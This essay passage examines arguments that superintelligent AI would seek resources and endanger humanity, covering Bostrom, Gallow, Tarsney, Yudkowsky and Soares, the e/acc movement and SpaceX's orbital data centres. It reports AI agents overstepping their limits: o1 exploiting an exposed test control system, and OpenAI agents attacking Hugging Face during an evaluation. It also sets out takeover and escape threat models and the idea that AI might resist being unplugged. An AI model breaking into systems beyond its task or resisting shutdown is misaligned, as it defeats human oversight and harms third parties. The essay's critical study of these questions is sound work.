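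Bostrom argues that even modest goals can lead a machine to expand into space. A machine whose goals concern only its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to build defences, and to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet. With self-copying probes, expansion would take little effort, because the machine would need only one successful launch and the copies would carry out the rest of the expansion. Even a very small benefit could therefore justify expanding.

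He makes a similar point about the 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so each further check has some value to it, however small. If checking has no downside and nothing else it could do is worth more, the machine keeps checking and acquires more resources to check with.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that extra checks have no downside for the machine. Suppose the machine starts with a one in ten chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If its goals include a penalty for each check equal to a billionth of the value of the whole task, it stops after eight. A tiny penalty for using resources is enough to keep this machine from expanding, provided that its builders know how to install one and it lasts.

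Yudkowsky doubts that the laziness would last. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, he argues that a lazy machine might build a successor that isn't lazy, since that could be the easiest way to do the job. He also expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals, and only one of them has to be open-ended for the machine to try to use the whole Sun. If each of a hundred goals independently had a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent.

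The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion, because a machine with a hundred goals has a hundred chances to end up with some concern for people, especially if it learned from human writing.

Bostrom limits the thesis in several ways that later retellings tend to drop. If space technology takes a lot of resources, a machine may find expansion a waste of effort, and one that starts late may find that others have taken everything. He says that strategic reasoning between rival superintelligences could change his conclusions in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". His strongest claims are about a single machine with no serious rivals.

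### What rationality alone implies

So far the argument rests on examples, and it's easy to pick examples that work. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow instead considers goals picked at random. He imagines an agent called Sia and assumes nothing about her desires, so every outcome is equally likely to be the one she wants most. He then asks whether instrumental rationality still pushes her towards Bostrom's list of aims.

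Gallow proves that, for any two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With more options, he finds some biases. Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average, and an average is seldom the best of several options. She also tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and to make choices that leave her more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving herself, and he concludes that rationality gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

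The preference for more choices could still make Sia more likely to acquire resources. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and Sia can choose freely among the rooms once inside. If she ranks all four rooms at random, her favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. Resources might work like the second door, since there are many more things you can do with a planet than without one. In that case, even if every complete plan were equally likely to be the best, the best plan would probably start with acquiring resources.

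Gallow accepts that this effect exists but says it competes with the preference for certainty, because the more options you keep open, the harder it is to predict what you will do. He says he has no idea which would be stronger in a given case. He asks critics who object that a real AI's desires won't be random to say which probabilities they would use instead. Random goals are a poor model of what developers will get, since developers choose the training data and the tests, but his request is fair because nobody has a well-supported alternative.

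In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis that gaining power is a convergent instrumental goal. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by generating them at random, and shows that the thesis holds on several definitions of power. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options by how much power they give. Often neither option gives an agent more power in general, and you can't predict which it will choose without knowing what it wants.

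Tarsney argues that the thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would bring about its favourite, whatever that was. The thesis is therefore a poor guide to how an office assistant would behave, but a better guide to how a machine that could take over the solar system would. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider extinction argument, partly because he thinks it's unclear whether aligning AI (getting it to want what we want it to want) will be hard. He also reports that David Thorstad, whose objection to longtermism depended on continuing risk, has examined the theorems about power-seeking and found that they don't strongly support fears of catastrophe.

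These results all assume that the machine maximises expected utility, meaning it scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest average score. Omohundro argues that advanced machines would come to do this because any other way of choosing leaves them open to exploitation. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste time and energy travelling in circles. Bostrom is less convinced, noting that an agent that never meets a swindler loses little by having somewhat inconsistent beliefs. Tarsney uses the assumption but is sceptical of such arguments for it.

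Another doubt is whether the machine would keep its goal. Bostrom reasons that a paperclip maximiser that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them, so, judged by its current goal, it should prevent the change. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require this, because it only requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. If they are right, you can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it would pursue paperclips for the centuries it might take to use up a planet. It might still do so because of how its builders trained it.

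### The 2025 book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rewrote the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), focusing mainly on the second premise. Engineers grow an AI system more than they design it, because a training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners. They expect a trained superintelligence's goals to be just as loosely connected to what its makers wanted.

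On this account, the machine would have strange preferences of its own, and the world that best satisfied them would almost certainly not contain people. This could happen even if no programmer mistakenly gave it a goal such as making paperclips. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from the company that made it and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

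Reviewers disagreed about the book. In the *Guardian*, David Shariatmadari called it clear but found its conclusions hard to accept. The blogger Scott Alexander shared much of the alarm expressed in the book and thought it worth reading, but he considered catastrophe far from certain and had doubts about the story of Sable, which depends on a sudden technical leap. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the book very readable but its argument badly flawed.

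The most detailed criticism came from people who take AI risk seriously. William MacAskill, who had argued for strong longtermism with Greaves, objected to the comparison with evolution because developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a system, look for unwanted goals and train it again. He also thought the book moved too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to an AI that takes over. Clara Collier, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's case depends on AI advancing so fast that people get only one chance to make it safe, and that the book hardly argues for this.

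MacAskill's and Collier's objections are mostly to the second and fifth premises, which concern the machine's goals and its power to act on them. Neither objection depends on denying that resources are useful. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems, and other AI systems may be able to resist one that tries to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from weaker systems may not hold for the first system strong enough to take over.

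A 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, described by MIRI, offers some evidence about how trained systems behave. The model had to break into a program on another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found a control system for the test that had been left open by mistake. It used that system to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky thinks this persistence comes with the ability to solve hard problems. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn because that is how it wins, and says a version that gave pawns away would be no simpler to build.

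METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during a hacking evaluation, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. The attack supports the claim that agents will break into outside systems when doing so helps with a task, even if nobody asked them to. It doesn't show that the agents aimed to acquire unlimited resources, or that they had any goal that would outlast the evaluation.

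### Why not leave the Earth alone?

A machine with the whole solar system to use might not bother with one inhabited planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the physicist Frank Tipler as holding that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would simply leave us alone. The share of the Sun's light that strikes the Earth is

(R / 2d)²

where R is the Earth's radius, 6.4 million metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 billion metres. The answer is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

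In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky replies that a machine would need a reason to give up even a little energy. The businessman Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, and $77 is about the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he has no reason to. A machine that leaves a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth has slightly less energy for its goals, and if those goals don't include the welfare of anyone on Earth, it gets nothing in return.

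Benson-Tilsen and Soares made the point formally with a model that divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a score for the state of each. If the agent's score doesn't depend on what happens in one region, it will take that region's resources whenever doing so yields more than it uses up and the surplus improves its score elsewhere. This holds however many resources are available in other regions. To show that the agent would leave us alone, you have to show that the Earth's resources aren't worth what the agent would use up to take them.

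The model is deliberately simple, with one agent that knows everything, cleanly separated regions and no limit on how much the agent can plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it describes what a perfect maximiser would do rather than what any particular machine will do.

People could buy the Earth's sunlight from the machine only if it preferred what they can make with that sunlight to what it could make itself. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In the MIRI essay's example, one country makes hot dogs and buns in fewer hours than the other, yet trade saves the first an hour of labour and the second five. But the law assumes that each country will go on existing and keep its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many were sent to the glue factory because their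 work was worth less than the hay they ate.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades as long as trade gains it more than taking things by force. Trade might therefore protect people from a machine about as strong as they are, but it wouldn't protect them for long from one that kept getting stronger.

We might be better protected if the machine cared about us a little. Yudkowsky's essay is aimed only at people who think the size of the solar system protects us whatever the machine wants, and he doesn't deny that a machine that cared about us would spare us. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping eight billion people alive would take about 800 gigawatts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that because sparing us would take such a tiny share of its resources, a machine with a very slight preference for respecting existing people might well keep us alive.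 In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent strips a region it cares about only if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could care about what happens in that region, so the smaller the gain, the less concern is needed to save us.

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ counts only the light that reaches the Earth, and a real swarm would have to let more through. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so for people to see all of it, the gap at that distance has to be about 860,000 kilometres across. The gap would also have to follow the Earth, so each collector would have to turn aside as the planet passed behind it. This table compares several measures of the sacrifice and shows the same fraction of Arnault's fortune for each.

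| What the machine gives up | Share of the total | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | A thirtieth of a cent |
| Light that strikes the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Ten years' delay | 10⁻⁸ of a billion-year future | $1,700 |
| A moving gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | $2.3 million |
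| A permanent gap along the Earth's whole path | 0.7 per cent of the Sun's output | $1.3 billion |
| The Earth's matter | Half the mass of the four rocky planets | $86 billion |

A gap that let sunlight through wouldn't be enough to keep the Earth habitable, because the swarm would give off nearly all the energy it absorbed as infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power from the infrared as it now does from sunlight, but in a form that plants can't use. The gap would add sunlight to the infrared, and the Earth would warm by about 50 degrees. The builders would therefore have to shade the planet from the infrared as well. That would take little effort compared with building the swarm, but they would have to do it deliberately.

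The last row of the table is the hardest case for a slightly concerned machine. A machine that wants sunlight loses almost nothing by sparing the Earth, but one that wants rock or metal gives up a great deal. About a third of the Earth is iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips weighing a gram each. A machine building computronium would run short of energy long before it ran short of matter, so it has less use for the Earth's rock than a machine that wants to make things. This counts against the whole planet becoming computronium, but it doesn't protect the Earth from an indifferent machine if even a little extra matter is worth taking.

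Even a machine that cared slightly about humanity might keep us alive in a way most people would not want. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that cares about a region rearranges it to suit its own preferences. A machine might preserve humanity as a small exhibit, or keep a version of us that it had improved by its own standards.

### When would it come for the Earth?

In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, an engineer known for unlocking the iPhone. Hotz accepted that machines better than people at everything would probably exist within 15 to 50 years. He denied that one could gain enough power to kill humanity within ten years, citing the cost of computing, the need for new scientific data and the difficulty of building robots that copy themselves. He also thought machines would take matter from places where nobody would fight back. He estimated that they would use up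 the rest of the solar system's accessible matter and turn to the Earth's in about a thousand years.

Yudkowsky answered that exponential growth runs out of resources almost at once. Everything people have built weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids together weigh about 1.4 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so an industry that started with the mass of our buildings and machines would use them up after 30 doublings. At the doubling rate of an economy growing 3 per cent a year, that would take 700 years. At one doubling a year, it would take 30 years. Hotz's thousand years implies a doubling every 33 years, which is slower than the present world economy. Adding the Earth's matter would allow only a little over two more doublings.

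Hotz's estimate was therefore cautious about growth, and the dispute over automated industry bears directly on it. But he also concedes a lot by estimating when the machines would come for the Earth without giving any reason to think they never would. Although a delay of a thousand years would reassure anybody alive today, it makes almost no difference to a longtermist.

The machines could also endanger us before they needed any of the Earth's matter. They would start here, with our factories and power stations, and if their industry doubled every year, its waste heat would boil the Earth within 15 years. To keep people alive, the machines would have to leave well before then, even if this slowed them down. The ten-year delay in the table would matter little to a machine that could afford to wait, but a great deal if it were racing against a rival.

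Living things would also be most useful to a machine at this stage. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that plants and other biomass hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre of land. The total across Earth's land would supply humanity's present energy use for more than twenty years, but the Sun gives off as much in about 40 microseconds. Burning the forests might therefore help a machine that was still short of power, but it would add almost nothing once the machine had a Dyson swarm.

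Dismantling Earth would kill everyone within the first year. The whole process would take about 15,000 years by the method used for Mercury, assuming a surface temperature of 2,000 kelvin and one joule of heat for each joule of lifting.

Yudkowsky gave another reason for the machine to act early. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second with different goals, which would be a much more dangerous competitor than people are. He thought the first machine's obvious move would be to stop us making advanced chips. If so, the timing has little to do with a shortage of matter, and the matter available in the asteroids would not protect us.

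Hotz expected many superintelligences, each with reasons to lie to the others, so they would fight and divide up the losers' resources. Yudkowsky expected them to reach agreements and leave people out of them. If Hotz is right, people have some chance of playing the machines off against each other, though a war between superintelligences could be deadly for anyone nearby.

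## The accelerationist argument for spreading machine intelligence

Yudkowsky and Hotz argued about how soon machines would take the Earth's matter, and both treated this as bad for the people living there. Effective accelerationists look forward to machine intelligence spreading through the solar system and beyond, and some have no objection if the minds that get there aren't human.

Effective accelerationism grew out of live audio conversations on Twitter. Its name is a jibe at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible and includes many longtermists. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, one founder, who called himself Beff Jezos, recalls that the group bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. He announced the movement in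 May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied by asking what it was.

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google. Fortune (2023) reports that he and others in the movement think the only ethically justifiable course is to advance technology almost regardless of the consequences. He now runs Extropic, which designs energy-saving AI chips, so he has a financial interest in the future he recommends.

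### From thermodynamics to the Kardashev scale

The movement's central text is a long list of short notes. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argue roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
2. Life is matter of this kind. Evolution favours whatever copies itself best, and intelligence helps living things find more energy.
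3. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same, so capitalism is a form of intelligence.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and cleverer civilisations that capture more energy.
5. We should help this process along, let markets experiment freely, and not insist that intelligence stay in human bodies.

Most free energy lies far from the Earth. Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, thinks intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach it, and he calls himself a post-humanist. He expects people to come to see attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The *Notes* describe this as following the "will of the universe". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a grander version, in which the movement is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

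In a 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon measured progress by the Kardashev scale. He advised young people to find the work that would do most to move civilisation up the scale.

### What England's physics shows

The first step in the argument comes from the physicist Jeremy England. *Fuel Cuts, Part 2*, from PPEH, an environmental humanities programme at the University of Pennsylvania, traces his idea to the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Prigogine held that when an energy source pushes a system far from equilibrium, its particles tend to organise themselves in ways that dissipate more energy.

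England began with a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. For a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings,

P(A → B) / P(B → A) = e^(ΔS/k)

where P(A → B) is the chance that the system goes from state A to state B in a given time, P(B → A) is the chance that it runs exactly backwards, ΔS is the entropy that the forward process gives to the surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A 170-gram billiard ball rolling at two metres a second has 0.34 joules of energy, which friction turns into heat. At room temperature ΔS/k is then about 8 × 10¹⁹. The cloth could in principle give the heat back and set the ball rolling again, but this is less likely by a factor of e raised to that power.

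England extended the relation to compare two possible outcomes for a system continually supplied with energy from outside. An outcome is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, if simple steps lead to it, if the system dissipates a lot of energy on the way there, and if that amount varies little between paths. In 2017 he published two computer simulations that tested the idea. In one, a soup of 25 simulated chemicals sometimes settled into states that drew unusually strongly on their energy source. Matter can therefore look adapted to its surroundings without having evolved by natural selection.

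In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a writer on the forum LessWrong finds no mistake in the derivation but doubts that it can support the *Notes*. Dissipation is only one of four influences, and the others can outweigh it. Mercury receives and dissipates about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does, yet nothing lives there. Life doesn't add much dissipation on Earth, because sunlight that misses a tree still turns into heat when it warms the soil. Predicting whether a particular planet will produce life still requires studying its chemistry.

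The universe as a whole also fails to meet England's conditions, since nothing outside it supplies it with energy. A reader of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes England's 2015 warning that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true". The *Notes* leave out the conditions and say that the universe exponentially favours such futures. England's equation does not include intelligence or markets, so the *Notes* need separate evidence for those.

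For markets, they cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, if w is the growth rate of each type in a population,

d(mean of w)/dt = variance of w

Suppose half of an economy grows at 1 per cent a year and the other half at 3 per cent. The average growth rate is 2 per cent, and at first it rises by a hundredth of a percentage point each year as the faster-growing part takes over. Verdon concludes that regulators slow progress when they suppress variety. But the theorem is about growth, and the fastest-growing business may harm its customers. Selection also reduces variety. After 300 years, the faster-growing part would make up more than 99 per cent of this economy, leaving almost no variety unless something kept adding more. This is a problem for accelerationists because they rely on competition to prevent monopoly.

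### Energy use as a measure of good

Even if England's result did extend to civilisations, it would describe what tends to happen, and we couldn't infer from that what we ought to want. A reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines because the universe wills that the patient's nutrients return to the soil.

If the tendency were a law like gravity, nobody would need a movement to support it. The second law of thermodynamics is such a law, and it holds whether people build a Dyson swarm, ban computers or die out. Under the second law, total entropy will not fall, but the law does not determine how fast entropy rises, and accelerationists care about the speed.

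Verdon might answer that we should still prefer the futures that dissipate most. The table compares four arrangements around the Sun and shows why this can't be right. Entropy production is in joules per kelvin per second, calculated from the temperature at which the Sun's energy finally escapes.

| Around the Sun | Entropy given off | Kardashev rating | Minds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9 × 10²² | 0.73 | None |
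| A shell of dust at 300 K | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.73 | None |
| Computers at 300 K multiplying random numbers | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.06 | None |
| Computers at 300 K running happy minds, if that is possible | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.06 | Very many |

Dust produces as much entropy as minds do. If entropy were the goal, the best use of the Sun would be to collapse it into a black hole, which would create trillions of times as much entropy as the swarm could in ten billion years.

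The Kardashev scale does better because it counts only the energy a civilisation uses, but it still doesn't distinguish between the last two rows. In the interview, Verdon complains that a morality based on pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs, but his own measure counts electricity used by a slot machine the same as electricity used by a hospital.

He prefers it because he thinks physics can define it objectively. He says suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics, and pain is only a noisy signal that an organism may not persist. But nothing in physics makes persistence good either. Later in the same interview he objects to central control of AI because it would cause suffering and oppression, which suggests that he treats suffering as more than a signal when deciding what to oppose.

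He also links the measure to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms act to minimise a quantity called free energy, which is roughly how badly their expectations match what they sense. This quantity shares some mathematics with the free energy in sunlight or fuel, but minimising it isn't the same as collecting as much of that physical energy as possible.

The *Notes* claim that consciousness appears once an intelligence is complex enough, and that we needn't worry about "zombies", machines that are intelligent but feel nothing, because conscious machines would outcompete them. The *Notes* give no evidence for this, and the companies they treat as intelligent organisms are a likely counterexample. Companies have outcompeted individual craftsmen in most industries, yet hardly anybody thinks a company feels anything.

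Even somebody who accepts energy capture as the measure has little reason to hurry. The energy a civilisation captures over its whole future depends mostly on whether it survives, so Bostrom's comparison between risk and delay applies to joules as well as to lives. An accelerationist could reply that a machine which killed us would go on capturing energy, so nothing important would be lost, but Verdon doesn't appear to want to argue this. A reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends him against the charge that he would accept a murderous AI, saying that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness has less value. If so, he values energy because conscious beings can use it, and the argument has to be about what happens to those beings.

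### The case without the thermodynamics

Growth has greatly improved people's lives. Two centuries ago about four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty-five do. Much of that improvement needed energy to pump clean water, make fertiliser and power hospitals. Billions of people still use very little energy, and better technology would help them. An accelerationist can reasonably say that people who want to slow technology down seldom count the lives lost to delay.

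This record supports growth that reaches people, but the link between energy use and well-being weakens as countries get richer. Americans use more than twice as much energy per person as Italians but die about five years younger. It would be rash to assume that because electricity improves life in a village, a swarm that uses the Sun's whole output would bring similar benefits, particularly if its users are machines whose welfare nobody knows how to measure.

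Verdon's argument about central control is stronger. In the interview he calls a large gap in AI power the greatest danger, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict and dominate them. He argues that an authority strong enough to prevent this would attract people who want power, and anyone who captured its centre would control everything. Too little information would also reach the top for it to govern well. Hsu adds that a ban on powerful AI would have to be worldwide, because Singapore would win if it alone carried on.

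Longtermists have good reason to take this worry seriously, because a world government with a monopoly on AI would be well placed to make a society's values permanent. But Verdon exaggerates what a ban would require when he talks about controlling every person in a basement. Training the most powerful AI systems currently takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. As chips and methods improved, the ban would have to cover smaller sites, so his worry becomes more realistic the longer a ban lasts.

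His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, especially through open-source models. That would stop one group from holding all the power, but it would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them, including help with making a biological weapon. Developing AI faster doesn't necessarily spread it, since a race can leave the winner with the monopoly he fears.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of the accelerationists' optimism and distrust of central power. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he argues that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He depicts humanity with danger behind it and several paths ahead, some good and some bad, and doubts that pursuing profit alone will lead to the good ones. He favours technologies that protect people against other technologies. This approach is known as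 d/acc, where the d stands for defence or decentralisation.

Buterin and Verdon debated in April 2026 on *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm, a16z. One subject was whether acceleration can be steered at all, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. Verdon's free-market views don't settle that question, because he works hard to steer public opinion and AI policy himself.

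### Land, Andreessen and those who welcome successors

The *Notes* credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but he is much less interested in whether people benefit. According to La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza*, Land's *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) treated democracy as a brake on a capitalism that was heading for a technological singularity. In a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon, quoted in Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê writes that Land thinks capitalism is uniquely suited to bringing about human extinction and an artificial superintelligence. The Science and Culture Today article is hostile to Land, but even Lê's more sympathetic account presents his philosophy as an attack on human self-importance.

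Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 and named Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". He nevertheless wants technology and markets to make people richer, healthier and more numerous. He objects to slowing AI because it could save people who would otherwise die. This argument is about human welfare, so it would become an argument for stopping AI if AI turned out to be likely to kill everyone, whereas Land's would not.

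Some people think it would be good for machines to succeed us. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described future robots as our offspring, made by our minds instead of our genes. Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that humanity should prepare for an inevitable succession to AI and not fear it. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, in a private conversation called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist". Hsu also favors succession, saying that something will have gone badly wrong if an "ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future.

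These people don't need to appeal to thermodynamics, only to claim that a mind isn't worth less for being made of silicon. If a machine can think and feel as we do, it is hard to say why its mind should be worth less. But equal worth wouldn't give machines the right to replace people who want to go on living, just as the equal worth of foreigners doesn't give a foreign army the right to kill us.

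The comparison with children also assumes a lot about the successors. Parents usually hope their children will share some of what they love, and they don't expect their children to kill them. A paperclip maximiser would be our offspring in Moravec's sense, but few people would want it as a successor. Moravec himself expected competition in cyberspace to strip away everything human. Anyone who welcomes successors therefore has to care what kind they are, and so still faces the problem of giving machines good goals.

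### Verdon in 2026

Verdon says in the *Manifold* interview that he designed Beff Jezos as a character. He thought social media pushed opinion towards two extremes and that worry about AI already occupied one, so he took the opposite position to pull policy towards the middle. The writing from 2022 may therefore not reflect his considered beliefs in every line, though he still defends the physics and hopes to publish it in peer-reviewed papers.

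He used to want no centralisation in government, but now thinks some balance is necessary, with a few broad rules from the top. He might accept some regulation of AI one day, but for now he thinks none is best.

He is gentler than the *Notes* about the future of humanity. He wants people and machines to live in symbiosis and describes a future with genetically modified humans, human-machine hybrids and purely artificial minds in a halo of computers around the Sun. He says moving computing to a Dyson swarm would take some of the strain off the Earth, and he praises Musk's plan for computing satellites as e/acc gospel.

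He also thinks that people who dread AI help to bring about what they fear, a process he calls hyperstition. This claim has some support, since worries about superintelligence did inspire some of the people who founded today's AI companies. But studying a danger doesn't necessarily bring it about, just as engineers can study how bridges fail without causing them to collapse.

Verdon answers the extinction argument by saying that AI systems have little interest in their own survival, since they start up, do some work from a set of notes, and shut down again. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a task that the attack seemed to help with, not an interest in survival. Verdon grants that future systems might want to persist, and says that people who threaten to unplug them would then provoke a war.

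### Rivals for the Sun

His slogan is "accelerate or die", meaning that groups who hold back will lose out to those who don't. If one region's economy grows by 10 per cent a year and another's by 3 per cent, after fifty years the first will have grown 27-fold relative to the second. That could be fatal for the slower region if the faster one attacked it. Otherwise, the slower region would only be relatively poorer.

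Verdon claims that accelerationists have a literal evolutionary advantage, and Hsu jokes that anybody who disagrees can join the Amish. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years, growing much faster than that of their neighbours who use computers. They can live as they do because a powerful state protects them. People who decline to compete may therefore do well if those with more power leave them alone.

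In *On Eating the Sun* (2025), Jessica Taylor applied the competition argument to the Sun, the solar system's largest store of matter and energy. She predicts that within 10,000 years, advanced AI will have turned at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers and the machinery to support them, but she doesn't advocate doing so. She makes the forecast partly to give people a concrete milestone to debate, because they can't agree on what counts as human-level AI.

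Most writers on the scenario expect machines to use the Sun for its light, but Taylor thinks they will use it for its matter. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. One kilogram could in theory do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which is more than the number of bits the whole 300-kelvin swarm could erase each second at Landauer's limit. If computers can avoid erasing information, they need little power, and matter becomes the scarce resource. But Lloyd's computer is a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build anything like it.

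Taylor then argues that the Sun would be used whether several powers competed or one was in charge. If several compete, more computers give each of them an advantage, so each has a strong reason to take what it can before the others do, even if none of them thinks the result is good. She thinks a single power would still use the Sun, because it could later turn the machines into something else but could never recover fuel that the star had burned.

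Her readers questioned the engineering. Pulling the Sun apart takes about as much energy as it gives off in 20 million years, so doing it in 10,000 years would require about 2,000 times its present output. Fusion could supply that energy, since fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough to lift about 3,000 more off the Sun. But if the work produced only as much waste heat as the energy used for lifting, and that heat spread evenly in all directions, the Earth would warm to about 1,700 kelvin. Preserving the Earth would require working far more slowly or building an enormous shield.

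Another reader objected to how casually people discuss the idea, because most people would probably want to go on living on Earth and have children there. A government that respected their wishes would leave the Sun alone. It could put a thin swarm around the Sun and send probes to dismantle other stars, which the reader guessed would cause a delay of a few years at most. This is a good answer to Taylor's case of a single power, whose choice would depend on what it valued. It doesn't help if rivals are racing, unless they can agree to stop.

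Verdon doubts that they could. He says that if America and China agreed to pause AI, both would secretly carry on because the gains are too large to give up. But such competition is also the usual reason for making agreements. Fishing fleets that compete for the same catch can empty a sea that every owner would prefer to keep stocked, so they all have a reason to accept quotas. Such agreements work only if people can detect cheating. Nobody could dismantle a planet or a star in secret, because the waste heat would reveal the work. A rival could much more easily hide the earlier work on the AI that would design the machines.

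## SpaceX's licence for a million computing satellites

The plan for computing satellites that Verdon praised as e/acc gospel now has a government licence. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to let it launch up to a million satellites carrying AI data centres. The FCC, which licenses satellites' radio links, invited comments five days later. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" and cites Kardashev's 1964 paper on alien transmitters in a footnote. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, welcomed the proposal and repeated the phrase, according to Advanced Television's *FCC welcomes Musk’s 1m satellite plan* (2026).

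SpaceX later named the constellation Starmind, and the FCC authorised it with conditions on 25 November 2026. Computers in orbit could make money without ever leading to a Dyson swarm. Talk of the Kardashev scale could be useful to SpaceX even if the computers neither made money nor led to a swarm.

### The satellites and the licence

*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 metres across, each with a peak power of 250 kilowatts and a 110-square-metre radiator. SpaceX's first design, AI1, carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. The satellites would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up and send data by laser to one another and to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites.

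In March 2026 SpaceX sent the FCC a representative layout with 998,240 satellites. Half would follow orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, and half would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and keep a nearly fixed angle to the Sun. Each of those orbits would hold more than 11,000 satellites about four kilometres apart, so each satellite would pass a given point half a second after the one in front.

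TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'* explains that the licence authorises only certain radio links, for backup communication and for tracking and commanding satellites in an emergency. The FCC has not judged whether the computers will work or whether anyone will pay to use them.

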